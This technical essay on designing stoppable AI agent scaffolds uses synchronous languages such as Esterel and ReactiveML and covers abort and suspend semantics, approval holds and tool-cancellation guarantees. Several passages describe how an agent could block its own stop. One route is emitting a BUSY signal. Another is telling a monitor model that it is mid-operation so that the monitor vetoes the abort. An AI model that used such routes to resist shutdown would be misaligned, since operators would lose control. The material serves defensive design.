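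The Racket library also resolves unknown signals by running the waiting code several times, once for each combination of present and absent. Its documentation warns that changes to ordinary variables then happen more than once. By the same reasoning, code that calls a tool directly could do so during a trial run, even if the abort ultimately stops that code. A scaffold built on this library should emit a signal for each action and start the action only after the instant ends.

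### Repairs that let the agent block the stop

A programmer whose compiler has rejected the BUSY program will look for a repair. Berry's usual advice for an unintended cycle is to check for a missing `pre`, the operator that gives a signal's status in the previous instant. This breaks the cycle, because the past is already fixed:

```
abort
  sustain BUSY
when [STOP and not pre(BUSY)]
```

The compiler accepts this version, but the stop never works. The body emits BUSY in every instant, so `pre(BUSY)` is true whenever the abort tests its condition. Changing the original to a weak abort has the same result. The body runs first and emits BUSY, which makes the condition false, so the agent continues.

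Both repaired programs are deterministic and constructive, so the compiler accepts them. A causality error in a stop condition therefore deserves more attention than a routine fix, because it can be the only automatic warning that the code being stopped influences the stop.

### Stop conditions computed by a model

Some scaffolds might use a second model to monitor the agent and raise an alarm, or to judge whether it is currently safe to stop. The Esterel sources don't consider this arrangement, but their definitions determine much of how it would work.

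Like any model call, the monitor has to run outside the instant, so its answer arrives as an input. If that input is a signal called ALARM and the abort condition is `STOP or ALARM`, the monitor can stop the agent without the operator, but a mistaken, slow or manipulated monitor cannot prevent the operator from stopping it.

Berry explains that `or` between two signals is true as soon as either is present, even if the other's status is still unknown. If the program instead stores the two conditions as true-or-false values carried by signals, it has to wait until both values are known. A programmer should therefore test whether the operator's STOP is present, rather than test a value that other code computes.

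With the condition `STOP and not CRITICAL`, a monitor model that decides whether the current step is critical can block the abort. The compiler accepts the condition because CRITICAL is an input and there is no cycle within an instant. But CRITICAL may still depend on the agent through a path outside the program. If the monitor reads the agent's messages, the agent can write that it is in the middle of a delicate operation, and the monitor may then mark the step as critical. The causality analysis covers signals inside one reaction and cannot detect influence that passes through text and a second model.

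A programmer who wants to spare critical steps can limit the veto by nesting:

```
abort
  abort
    run AGENT_LOOP
  when [STOPPING and not CRITICAL]
when FORCE
```

A separate branch outside both aborts waits for the operator's STOP, emits STOPPING in every instant for the next five seconds, and then emits FORCE. The agent stops at the first instant in those five seconds that the monitor does not mark as critical, or at the end of the five seconds if there is no such instant. The time limit must come from a clock that neither model controls, and neither model's output may determine whether the program emits FORCE.

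### SL and ReactiveML

Other languages avoid causality cycles by changing how a program reacts to absence. André mentions SL, a relative of Esterel in which a program can react at once to a signal's presence but must wait until the next instant to react to its absence. In SL, `present S else emit S end` causes no contradiction, because S is absent in one instant and present in the next.

This removes the need for a causality analysis but rules out strong abort in Esterel's sense. A strong abort has to establish that the stop signal is absent in the current instant before it runs its body. If a program can only establish absence at the end of the instant, it can no longer run the body in that instant.

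ReactiveML, which adds synchronous processes to OCaml, follows the same approach. Mandel, Pasteur and Pouzet explain in *ReactiveML, Ten Years Later* that its abort, written `do p until S`, is always weak. Any code in `p` can still run in the instant when S is emitted. The runtime keeps a tree with a node for each active abort or suspension, and each node lists the computations to continue in the next instant. If S was emitted, the runtime removes the abort's node and everything below it at the end of the instant, so none of that code runs again.

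For an agent scaffold, ReactiveML has one clear advantage over Esterel. Its programs can create new processes while they run, and its runtime is designed for tens of thousands of them. This suits a model that decides during a task how many sub-agents it needs. The tradeoff is that the agent can start one more action after the stop.

ReactiveML's programmers also lose the causality error that could warn them when an agent's own BUSY signal can block its stop, because every program is free of causality cycles by construction. According to Mandel and colleagues, the delays also mean that a programmer cannot always divide a process into parts without changing its behaviour, since replacing one process with two that communicate can shift a result to a later instant.

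ReactiveML's `do p when GO` could restore the stronger stop, because it runs the body only in instants in which GO is present. If a process outside the agent emits GO in every instant while the agent is allowed to work, the operator can stop the agent by having that process withhold the signal. The body then does not run even in the instant of the stop. A fault that prevents GO from being emitted also halts the agent, which is the safer way to fail. The design works only if no other process emits GO on the agent's behalf.

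## Suspension and clock gating

An operator may want to check an agent's next step without ending its work. Suspension keeps a computation's state unchanged, whereas abort ends the computation and discards its state. Berry compares abort to Ctrl-C in Unix, which kills a program, and suspension to Ctrl-Z, which pauses it so that the user can resume it later.

### The suspend statement

The statement `suspend p when S` starts `p` at once and tests `S` in every later instant. If `S` is present, `p` doesn't run, emits nothing and keeps its current state. If `S` is absent, `p` runs normally. As with `abort`, adding `immediate` makes the statement test `S` in the starting instant too.

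The signal has to be present in every instant of the pause. To build a hold from two buttons, a programmer can use a small loop that runs beside the agent:

```
loop
  await PAUSE;
  abort sustain HOLD when RESUME
end loop
```

A scaffold needs both a hold and a stop, and their nesting matters. One of Berry's examples puts an abort inside a suspension. With the signals renamed, it reads:

```
suspend
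  abort
    sustain ACT
  when STOP
when HOLD
```

The table compares this program with one that puts the abort on the outside.

| Instant | Inputs present | Suspend outside | Abort outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HOLD | ACT | ACT |
| 2 | none | ACT | ACT |
| 3 | HOLD | frozen | frozen |
| 4 | HOLD, STOP | frozen | ends |
| 5 | none | ACT | over |
| 6 | STOP | ends | over |

In instant 4, the operator presses stop while the agent is on hold. If the suspension encloses the abort, the abort is frozen too and does not test STOP, so the agent starts working again in instant 5. Premise 2 therefore also requires that no suspension enclose the operator's abort.

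Suspended instants do not count for the body. For a signal S declared inside the body, `pre(S)` gives its status in the last instant in which the body ran. Similarly, `await 10 MINUTE` inside the body counts only the minutes that pass while the agent is running.

### Clocks in Lustre and in hardware

Lustre freezes computations with clocks, which are sequences of true and false values. The equation `X = E when B` gives X the value of E when B is true and no value at other instants. Anything computed from X alone also runs only when B is true. The `current` operator fills the gaps with X's last value.

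| Instant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| B | true | false | true | true | false | true |
| X = E when B | 10 | | 30 | 40 | | 60 |
| pre(X) | undefined | | 10 | 30 | | 40 |
| current(X) | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

In instant 6, `pre(X)` is 40, the value from instant 4. The 50 from instant 5 is lost, just as a suspended Esterel body misses the signals of the instants it skips.

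A programmer can also make a whole component run only when a condition holds. Verimag's Lustre V6 manual calls this an activation condition. To freeze a component, the program has to sample the component's inputs. If it samples only the outputs, the component still receives every input and its state keeps changing unseen. Similarly, a scaffold that only hides an agent's requests during a hold does not freeze the agent, because the agent's code continues to count, time out and move on to later steps.

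In a chip, registers store the state and take new values when a clock signal ticks. Logic gates between them compute the outputs and the next values. Clock gating withholds the tick from part of the chip, so its registers keep their old values. Engineers usually do this to save energy. According to Berry's lecture slides *Esterel et SCADE, de la recherche à l'industrie* (2014), clock gating is equivalent to weak suspension, a variant of suspend that Klaus Schneider proposed. The logic gates still react to the current inputs while the registers are frozen, so a weakly suspended body can still emit outputs. Berry's compiler can implement weak suspension with a clock gate or with a multiplexer, a switch that can feed each register its old value.

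Suppose a body in state *s* would normally move to state *s′* and emit output *o*. In an instant in which the suspension signal is present, the results are:

| Form | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Strong suspension (Esterel's `suspend`) | *s* | none |
| Weak suspension (clock gating) | *s* | *o* |

All these mechanisms freeze the state by making the next state equal to the current one, but they differ in what the rest of the program receives during the freeze.

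Weak suspension would be dangerous around an agent's actions. If the body is frozen in a state that emits SEND_EMAIL, it emits it in every suspended instant, so a hold of 100 instants could send 100 emails. Under Berry's rule, the body can also exit an enclosing trap while suspended. A weakly suspended body with completion code *k* returns max(*k*, 1), which turns finishing (0) into pausing (1) but lets a trap exit (2 or more) take effect. Strong suspension always returns 1, so it is the right form for holding an agent. Weak suspension could still be useful for a status display that should stay up to date during the hold.

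### Holding an agent for approval

Suppose the agent's code emits ASK before a risky tool call, and ASK raises a HOLD that suspends the same code in the same instant. The compiler rejects this program because it contains a causality cycle: ASK triggers HOLD, but the code can emit ASK only if HOLD is absent. The programmer can fix it by raising HOLD one instant after ASK.

This fix is incomplete if the agent has parallel branches. One branch can ask for approval in the same instant that another starts a tool, and that tool then runs while the user is still deciding.

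Current agent frameworks have a very similar problem. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six of them, five of which can pause to ask for approval before a tool runs. In all five, an action in a parallel branch went ahead during the pause. Khan also ran 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, which executes an agent as a graph of steps and runs independent steps together in rounds. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval request took effect during the pause, but none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later rounds did. A synchronous hold that starts one instant late would likewise let the current instant's actions through and block later ones.

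The problem also occurs with real models. In live tests, an action got through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural tasks from an existing benchmark, the gap was still there but had no effect, because the models made their changes one at a time.

Esterel can close the gap because every part of the program can read ASK in the instant it occurs. The agent's code can emit a request for each tool instead of starting the tool itself. Code outside the suspended body then starts tools only in instants without ASK, and stores requests made in instants with ASK until the user decides. This creates no cycle as long as the agent's code does not need an answer in the same instant.

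A hold freezes the scaffold's state, meaning its position in the code, its variables and its counters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that in LangGraph, the program saves this state to storage and returns control to its caller, so a pause can last for days. The world keeps changing during the pause, so the approved action may no longer be a good idea by the time it runs.

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) measured how quickly approvals expire in five simulated self-managing systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of actions that were acceptable when checked were no longer acceptable eight simulation steps later. These rates do not transfer directly to agents waiting for a person, but a wait of several hours leaves plenty of time for conditions to change.

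Their remedy gives each approval a lifetime, estimated by dividing the distance from the safety limit by the recent rate of change. For example, suppose an action is acceptable while a network loses at most 10% of its packets. If the loss is currently 4% and has been changing by 2 percentage points per step, the approval lasts (10 − 4) / 2 = 3 steps. After that, the system uses a safe fallback. The remedy reduced the expiry rates to between 0% and 1.8%, although some of the reduction may come from blocking more actions. Because the lifetime is only an estimate, a sudden change can make the action unsafe before the approval expires.

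Many approvals depend on facts with no numerical margin. For these, a scaffold can check again just before it acts. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) distinguish two such checks, using the example of a data snapshot that an agent wants to promote. A version check fails after any change to the snapshot, even an audit update. A predicate check tests whether the snapshot is still eligible, so it fails after a failed validation but not after an audit update. The predicate check seems better suited to long holds, in which harmless changes are common, but someone has to write down which facts make the action safe.

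A timer for anything in the outside world, such as a credential's expiry, belongs outside the suspended body, while a limit on the agent's working time belongs inside it. Suppose an eight-hour hold begins 20 minutes into the life of a 60-minute access token. A timer inside the suspended body will still show 40 minutes left after the hold, although the token has expired. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, rechecks permissions when it starts a new process from a saved state and drops any that have expired or been revoked. Its saved states also exclude some running tasks and the state of outside services. Remote jobs can therefore continue during a hold, and a reply may arrive while the agent's code cannot read it.

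### Continuing or starting afresh

When a hold ends, the scaffold can let the agent continue or restart it. *Modal Reactors* adds both options to Lingua Franca, a language that coordinates components written in ordinary programming languages. A component can have several modes, with only one active at a time. A history transition resumes a mode where it left off, and a reset transition starts it from the beginning.

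The paper's example alternates between two modes every second. Each mode has a timer that first fires after 100 milliseconds and then every 750, and each firing schedules an output for 500 milliseconds later. The first mode's timer fires at 850 milliseconds, so an output is due at 1,350. But the program leaves the mode at 1,000, with 350 milliseconds of the delay remaining. When a history transition re-enters the mode at 2,000, the delay resumes and the output occurs at 2,350.

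The second mode's timer fires at 1,850 milliseconds, and the program leaves that mode at 2,000. The program re-enters it at 3,000 through a reset transition, which discards the pending output and restarts the timer. The timer next fires at 3,100.

A history transition suits a quick approval, while a reset is better after a rejection or a wait that has left the agent's plan out of date. A reset in Lingua Franca restores ordinary variables only if the programmer asks for it, because they often hold resources such as open connections. A restarted agent could therefore keep an old permission flag. In Esterel, restarting a body also resets the variables declared inside it to their initial values.

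Agent frameworks differ in what they mean by resuming. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compares their documentation. CrewAI's documentation promises that completed work will not be repeated. LlamaIndex Workflows replays the step that was waiting, and its documentation tells developers to make that step safe to repeat. LangGraph stores the results of completed tasks and reuses them.

The frameworks did not always behave as documented. In Khan's tests, CrewAI repeated completed actions, and LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded if the operating system had killed its process. When several LangGraph processes answered the same approval request at once, every process carried out the approved action in most of these tests, so one approval could lead to several payments.

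A suspended Esterel program continues from the exact point where it paused, so it doesn't need to replay anything. But this applies only while the program is still running. If the computer restarts during a two-day hold, the surrounding software has to restore a saved state, and the definition of `suspend` doesn't cover whether that state is complete or recent. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that restoring local state cannot undo actions in the outside world, and that the model may word its next request differently after a restore.

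### What an interruption does to the model

A hold between two model calls doesn't change the model's parameters. If each request contains the whole history, as in Codex, and the scaffold sends the same text, the model receives the same input after a week's pause as after a second's. The pause can therefore affect the model only through text that the scaffold adds or cuts off, and the model can't take the lost week into account unless the scaffold adds text about it.

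Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, studied such changes in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They first let a model solve a problem without interruption. They then cut its reasoning between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted an interruption and let the model continue.

The study used two kinds of interruption. Time-constrained interruptions either end the reasoning and require an answer (a hard interrupt) or are requests to hurry (a soft interrupt). Update-driven interruptions correct the problem statement, for example by changing the range of scores that a jury can give. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2 on mathematics and programming problems.

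After hard interrupts, accuracy was mostly higher the later the cut came, so partial reasoning was still useful. But the experiments also revealed three kinds of failure:

| Failure | Interruption | What the model does | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning leakage | Hard interrupt | Continues reasoning inside its answer | Answers up to 10 times as long |
| Panic | Soft interrupt | Abandons its reasoning almost at once and answers wrongly | Accuracy drops of up to 30% |
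| Self-doubt | Update | Questions the correction and keeps to the original problem | About 80% of errors after updates at the 30% point |

Reasoning leakage matters most for stopping an agent. On programming problems, models that had to answer immediately often continued their reasoning in code comments. Closing the reasoning block therefore doesn't end the computation, so a scaffold that must stop the model has to end the generation.

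Updates caused the largest losses, and late ones reduced accuracy by up to 60%. Wu and colleagues reduced self-doubt by adding a short note, written as if by the model, stating that the update came from the user. The note solved the problem on the two easier mathematics sets but only partly helped on competition mathematics and programming. With it, continuing usually took fewer tokens in total than starting again. For GPT-OSS on programming problems, the total never exceeded 110% of the original reasoning's length.

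None of these experiments paused the reasoning and then resumed it unchanged, so they show how models react to the content of an interruption rather than to a pause. They also cover only single interruptions in self-contained problems, whereas an agent has usually acted on its environment by the time someone interrupts it.

*When Users Change Their Mind* tested agents in that situation on 165 web tasks with six models. By default, the new message arrived after 60% of the actions in the agent's original run. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, while Mistral-Large-3 completed about 23%. Opus completed 70 tasks that it had failed in comparison runs without the message, and failed one that it had completed. Since the comparison runs never received the added requirement, the results show that agents can use an update,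 but they don't measure how much better the agents would have done with the full request from the start. The models in both studies are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may cope better.

For an approval hold, the user's answer therefore matters more than the length of the wait. After a plain "yes", the scaffold can run the tool and add its result to the history as if there had been no pause. "Yes, but use the other folder" is an update, which the model might ignore or only partly follow. The scaffold should then ask the model for a new tool call and check that it names the right folder before running it. If the change affects most of the plan, restarting the task with a corrected request may be more reliable than continuing, even if it uses more tokens.

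## Model calls and tool calls as external tasks

Model calls and most tool calls take too long to run inside an instant, so a scaffold runs them as external tasks. Premise 4 of the claim was that these tasks end on command. Esterel has a statement for starting and stopping them. The statement's definition determines what the program does when a reply and a stop arrive together, but not what the task does after the stop.

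### The exec statement

The `exec` statement starts an external task and waits for its result:

```
exec MODEL (CALL)(HISTORY) return REPLY
```

MODEL is a task that the programmer implements in another language. HISTORY is the text to send, and CALL is the variable that receives the result. REPLY is the return signal, a special input that reports the end of the task. Berry requires each `exec` to have its own return signal, because that signal identifies which task has finished. The program cannot emit a return signal itself.

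When an `exec` starts, its branch of the program waits and all other branches continue. REPLY can arrive only in a later instant, so an `exec` inside a loop always provides the delay that the compiler requires. Once REPLY is present, the program updates CALL and the branch continues in the same instant.

If a surrounding statement aborts an unfinished `exec`, the program issues a kill signal for the task. If a surrounding statement suspends the `exec`, the program issues a suspension signal in every instant of the pause. Berry's slides *Esterel de A à Z* (2018) list long computations, network calls and robot arm movements as uses for `exec`. In the interface they describe, Esterel v5 keeps a small record for each `exec`, with bits for start, kill, active and suspended, and the programmer writes four handlers that start, kill, suspend and resume the real task.

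For a command on the same machine, the kill handler can ask the operating system to end the process, and the suspend handler can freeze it. For remote model calls, OpenAI's guide to long-running requests describes how to start, check and cancel a response, but not how to pause one, so a suspend handler can only hold back the reply.

The record also contains a number unique to each run of the task, because an `exec` in a loop uses the same return signal every time. Suppose an operator stops an agent and gives it a new job, and then the reply to the old job arrives. If the surrounding software passes the old reply on as REPLY, the program treats it as the answer to the new job and may run a tool call meant for the old one. To prevent this, the software has to compare the numbers and drop the old reply.

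### When a reply and a stop arrive together

Suppose the agent's code asks the model for a tool call and then runs it:

```
exec MODEL (CALL)(HISTORY) return REPLY;
exec TOOL (RESULT)(CALL) return DONE
```

The model's reply is a request to delete a folder, and it arrives in the same instant as the operator's STOP or HOLD. The outcome depends on the statement around these two lines:

| Surrounding statement | Model's reply | Deletion |
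|---|---|---|
| `abort ... when STOP` | Discarded | Never starts |
| `weak abort ... when STOP` | Accepted | Never starts, but only because TOOL is an `exec` |
| `suspend ... when HOLD` | Missed, unless the surrounding software repeats it | Starts after the hold if the reply is repeated |

Under the strong abort, the body doesn't run in the instant of the stop, so CALL keeps its old value and the second line never starts. The program issues no kill signal for the model call because the call has already finished.

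The discarded reply still cost money, and the operator may want to know what the model was about to do. Berry shows that a program can test the return signal after the abort:

```
abort
  run AGENT_LOOP
when STOP do
  present REPLY then emit LOG_UNUSED end
end abort
```

The log should be separate from the conversation history. If the user later continues the conversation and the history contains the deletion request without a result, the model could treat the folder as deleted. *Asynchronous Tool Usage for Real-Time Agents* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related problem in voice agents, where a user may start speaking while the model is halfway through writing a tool call. The system can either drop the incomplete call or record it as cut off. In both cases, a separate "request sent" message in the history shows whether the call went out.

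Under the weak abort, the body runs one last time. The program accepts the reply, reaches the second line and starts TOOL, but the abort ends TOOL in the same instant. Berry calls such a task stillborn. The program sends neither a start nor a kill signal for it, so the folder remains.

This protection depends on starting the tool with `exec`. If the second line were `emit DELETE(CALL)`, the program would send the output in the same instant as the stop, and the deletion would go ahead. The same would happen if the body emitted a request to a component outside the abort and that component started the tool. A strong abort is safe in both cases if the request is emitted inside it.

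Suspension carries the opposite risk. A suspended `exec` doesn't react to REPLY, so if the signal is present for only one instant during the suspension, the agent misses it and waits forever. Berry makes the environment responsible for keeping the return signal present until the suspension ends. The environment can use the suspension signals to tell which tasks are suspended in each instant.

A missed DONE is worse than a missed REPLY because the tool has already acted, perhaps by sending an email, while the agent is still waiting for confirmation. If an operator restarts the stuck agent, it may send the email again.

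### HipHop and its kill clause

HipHop applies Esterel's ideas to web programs, where most of the slow work is network requests. *Hop and HipHop* (Berry and Serrano, 2013) presents it as an extension of Hop, a web programming platform. One example in the paper is a music player that sends several image requests in parallel and aborts the rest when the first one returns. A global stop surrounds the whole player, and outer preemptions take priority over inner ones, as in Esterel.

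Esterel can express the same race with a single `exec` that lists several tasks. If two results arrive in the same instant, the program uses the one listed first. A scaffold could use this to send a question to three models and continue with the first answer it receives. The slower calls would only waste some money. Racing three tools that each book a flight would be a mistake, because a second tool might complete its booking before the kill signal reaches it.

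*HipHop.js* (Berry and Serrano, 2020) presents a later version that compiles to plain JavaScript and runs in unmodified JavaScript environments. This makes it a more practical choice than Esterel v5 for a present-day scaffold. Berry's lecture includes a small HipHop.js program that resembles such a scaffold. It sends a French text to a translation service to get English and Spanish versions, then has each version translated back into French. Each result has a coloured marker that is red during the request and green afterwards. Whenever the user changes the text, the program abandons all unfinished translations and starts again.

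HipHop.js replaces the four handlers with an `async` block and an optional `kill` clause. *Interactive Music and Synchronous Reactive Programming* (2020) uses them for a metronome. The `async` block starts an ordinary JavaScript timer that triggers a new instant every second, and the `kill` clause clears the timer when the program ends the block for any reason.

The clause is optional. If a programmer left it out, the abort would end the block in the synchronous program, but the timer would keep firing. A tool called from the block would also keep running. When the clause is present, the language guarantees that it runs, but whether the timer or tool stops depends on the code the programmer puts in it.

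The same paper has an even clearer example of a task outside the program's control. Some of its instruments are electronic, but a human musician can also play a part by following the program's instructions. For the musician, the kill signal is a request to stop playing.

HipHop.js has one drawback for a scaffold that has to stop reliably. Like the Racket library, it reports causality cycles only at run time.

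### A scaffold with two sub-agents

The following program combines these parts. A planner divides a job between two sub-agents, a gate checks every tool call, and the operator has a pause button and a stop button. The code is close to Esterel but omits declarations and the division of the plan.

Each sub-agent is a copy of this module:

```
module SUBAGENT:
  trap FINISHED in
    loop
      exec MODEL (CALL)(HISTORY) return REPLY;
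      if IS_ANSWER(CALL) then exit FINISHED end if;
      if ALLOWED(CALL) then
        exec TOOL (RESULT)(CALL) return DONE
      else
        RESULT := REFUSED
      end if;
      HISTORY := APPEND(HISTORY, CALL, RESULT)
    end loop
  end trap
end module
```

The ALLOWED test is the tool gate. It looks up the requested tool in a short list, and if the tool is not there, the model receives a refusal as the result. ALLOWED, IS_ANSWER and APPEND run inside the instant, so they must be fast. The MODEL task should therefore search the reply for a tool call before returning, and HISTORY can be a reference to text stored elsewhere.

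The main program starts the planner, then both sub-agents, and handles the buttons:

```
  abort
    suspend
      exec MODEL (PLAN)(JOB) return REPLY_P;
      [
        run SUBAGENT [signal REPLY_A / REPLY, DONE_A / DONE]
      ||
        run SUBAGENT [signal REPLY_B / REPLY, DONE_B / DONE]
      ]
    when HOLD
  when immediate STOP
||
  loop
    await PAUSE;
    abort sustain HOLD when RESUME
  end loop
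```

The renaming in square brackets gives each sub-agent its own return signals. The abort is strong and immediate, and it encloses the suspension, so the stop button also works during a pause.

One possible run looks like this:

| Instant | Inputs | Reaction | Tasks still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Starts the planner's model call | Planner's call |
| 2 | REPLY_P | Starts a model call for each sub-agent | Calls for A and B |
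| 3 | REPLY_A: run the tests | Gate allows it; starts the tests | Tests, call for B |
| 4 | PAUSE, REPLY_B: send an email | Suspends both sub-agents | Tests, on hold |
| 5 | RESUME, REPLY_B again | Gate refuses the email; starts B's next model call | Tests, call for B |
| 6 | STOP, REPLY_B: delete a folder | Ends both sub-agents; issues a kill signal for the tests | Tests, until they end |
| 7 | DONE_A | None | None |

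In instant 4, sub-agent B's reply arrives just as the operator presses pause. The paused program does not react to it, so the surrounding software keeps the reply and presents it again in instant 5.

In instant 6, the strong abort keeps the sub-agent's code from running, so its request to delete folders never reaches the gate. The gate would have allowed the request, because deleting folders is on its list. The program issues only one kill signal, for the tests, because B's model call has already finished.

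Premise 4 applies in instant 7, when the tests report that they have finished, either because the kill signal arrived too late or because they ignored it. The program doesn't react, since no `exec` is waiting for DONE_A any more. The program treats the agent as having ended in instant 6, but the tests ran to the end, and whatever they changed on the computer remains.

### How servers treat a cancelled request

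Esterel's definition guarantees that when an abort occurs, the program issues a kill signal for every unfinished task inside it. Whether a task then ends depends on the software that runs it, and the documentation for current tools and model servers contains few guarantees that it will.

The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, with the scaffold as the client and the program that provides a tool as the server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation "should" stop the work, free its resources and send no response. It "may" ignore the message if the request is unknown, has already finished or cannot be cancelled. The rules don't define which requests cannot be cancelled, so a tool that never stops early can still comply.

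Even a server that tries to stop usually depends on cooperative cancellation, which works only if the running code checks for a cancellation request and exits. According to the *Cancellation* page for the Model Context Protocol's Ruby library, the library doesn't forcibly end a tool's code. A long-running tool has to check a cancellation token periodically and exit by itself. If it never checks, it runs to the end and the library suppresses its response.

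Model servers follow a similar pattern. NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation Architecture* describes Dynamo, which distributes model requests across several machines. Cancelling a request automatically cancels its linked sub-requests, which is useful for a tree of calls. On each machine, however, the cancellation only sets a status that the inference engine has to check. In the example code, the engine checks before each resource-intensive step, so a step already under way runs to completion. Dynamo also has a stronger `kill` command, but it is only a preference, and some engines may not support it.

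NVIDIA warns that Dynamo's cancellation count on these machines is the number of cancellation signals they received, not the number of requests that ended. An operator who sees 100 cancellations therefore can't conclude that 100 computations stopped.

Some engines do react quickly. In an older version of vLLM, an open-source inference engine, an abort takes effect in the next iteration of the main loop. An iteration typically produces one token for each active request, so the delay is often tens of milliseconds, though it can be longer while the engine is processing a long prompt. NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation* says Triton, another of its servers, checks for cancelled requests at certain critical points.

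With OpenAI's models, the right kill handler depends on how the scaffold made the request. Closing the connection cancels an ordinary request. A background request is designed to keep running after the connection closes, so the scaffold has to call a separate cancel operation, which works only for background requests, according to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*. If a programmer switches a scaffold to background mode to avoid timeouts and forgets to change the kill handler, the stop button will no longer end model calls, and nothing in the synchronous program will indicate this.

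A request may still finish after the server confirms its cancellation. Jha (2025), in *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, reported cancelling a long request to GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's Azure service within a second of sending it. The service gave the status as "cancelled", but a few minutes later the status was "completed" and the full response was available. A volunteer moderator replied that cancellation was only "best effort". This is one user's report about an older model, and the service may have changed since, but it shows why a scaffold should ignore a late result even after the server has confirmed the cancellation, as the Model Context Protocol also advises.

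Premise 4 is therefore false in general. A model call that continues after the stop costs money, but the text it produces has no effect because the scaffold has stopped acting on it. The exception is a request that lets the provider run tools on its own servers, where a search or a piece of code may still run. A local or remote tool that continues after the stop is more serious, since it may still be deleting files or sending messages.

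### How long a stop takes

The time from the press of the button until everything has ended has four parts:

- *w*, the wait until the current instant ends
- *r*, the reaction that reads the stop
- *d*, the delivery of the kill signal to the task
- *q*, the time the task needs to shut down

The first two are the same for all tasks. If several tasks run in parallel and the kill signals go out together, the slowest task determines the total:

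*T* ≤ *w* + *r* + max(*dᵢ* + *qᵢ*)

Here *dᵢ* and *qᵢ* are upper limits for task *i*. The formula follows from the order of events and does not come from the Esterel literature, although Berry discusses a maximum delay for each reaction.

The table uses the earlier assumption that a reaction takes at most 2 milliseconds, so *w* and *r* are 2 milliseconds each. The other numbers are illustrative.

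| Task | *d* | *q* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local command that the operating system ends by force | 1 ms | 10 ms | 15 ms |
| Model call on a server that checks after every token | 100 ms | 50 ms | 154 ms |
| Remote tool that checks for cancellation every 5 seconds | 20 ms | 5 s | about 5 s |
| Remote tool that never checks and has 10 minutes left | 20 ms | 10 min | about 10 min |

If all four run at once, the agent's last task ends after about ten minutes. But the scaffold starts no new tasks after *w* + *r*, which is 4 milliseconds here. This shorter limit doesn't depend on the tasks, and it is the one a synchronous language can support. It corresponds to the narrow sense of interruption, in which the agent issues no further actions.

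The kill handlers can lengthen the delivery time. Suppose a scaffold has 20 open model calls, and each handler waits 100 milliseconds for the server to acknowledge the cancellation. If the handlers run one after another, the last one finishes after 2 seconds. If they also run inside the reaction, the instant lasts 2 seconds. Handlers should therefore queue their messages and return immediately, while separate threads deliver them.

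OpenAI's background requests add another delay to cancellation, because the cancel operation needs the response's ID, which the scaffold receives only in the server's first answer. If the stop comes after the request is sent but before that answer arrives, the handler has to keep track of the request and cancel it as soon as it has the ID.

If the network fails, *d* has no upper limit, and the server's design determines what happens to the task. Dynamo treats a lost connection as a cancellation, as does the Model Context Protocol for tools reached over the web, so a network failure tends to end the work once the server detects it. A background request continues, which is useful for reliability but bad for an emergency stop.

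Timeouts alone don't solve the problem. The Model Context Protocol recommends a time limit for every request, including a maximum that applies even if the tool keeps reporting progress. When the limit expires, the client stops waiting and sends the same cancellation as the stop button, which the tool can still ignore. To put a reliable limit on *q*, the operator needs a way to end the task without its cooperation, such as having the operating system kill a local process.

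Operators can also measure how a server handles cancelled requests. NVIDIA's *Request Cancellation Testing* describes a tool that sends requests in full, then disconnects from a chosen share of them after a set delay, as if a user had closed a browser tab. If operators also monitor the server's load, they can see whether it keeps computing after clients disconnect. The test gives typical values of *q*, not a guaranteed maximum.

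### Waiting for confirmation before a restart

Berry states that at most two instances of a task from the same `exec` can be active in one instant: an old one that the program is aborting and a new one that replaces it. This limit applies to the program's records, which treat a task as over once the program sends it a kill signal. If the real task keeps running after the signal, copies can accumulate. An operator who stops and restarts an agent five times could have six copies of the same command running, all writing to the same files.

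The documentation of an agent framework by trpc-group warns about a related mistake. A successful reply to a cancel request doesn't mean that the session is ready for a new run, and the developer should wait until the original run reports that it has ended. A synchronous scaffold can do the same after its abort:

```
abort
  sustain STOPPING
when immediate ALL_GONE;
emit STOPPED
```

The surrounding software makes ALL_GONE present once every task has confirmed that it has ended. Until then, the operator's screen can show "stopping" rather than "stopped", and the scaffold can refuse to start a new agent.

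Whether ALL_GONE is reliable depends on what the tools report. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, requires a receiver that cancels a request to send a response, which the sender can wait for. The basic rules of the Model Context Protocol advise servers not to respond to a cancelled request. A scaffold that receives nothing can't tell whether the tool has stopped, is still running or never received the cancellation message.

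An extension of the Model Context Protocol for long-running tasks closes part of this gap by letting the scaffold poll a task's status until the task reaches a final state. Cancellation is still cooperative, so the task may end as "completed" even though the operator pressed stop.

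## What a stop does not reach

A stop ends the work that a scaffold has started and still controls. It doesn't undo what the agent has already done or affect work that the scaffold has no record of. If the agent runs on several machines, the stop has to travel between them and may never arrive.

### Effects that outlast the agent

*Reactors* (Lohstroh, 2020) describes how some simulators save checkpoints, run ahead, and return to a checkpoint if a late message shows that they ran too far. Lohstroh considers this method unsuitable for software that operates in the real world, partly because some actions there are irreversible.

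A program can repair some of an agent's effects more fully than others. It only needs to close an open file or release a database lock, and it can largely make up for a payment with a refund, but it cannot make a recipient forget an email they have read.

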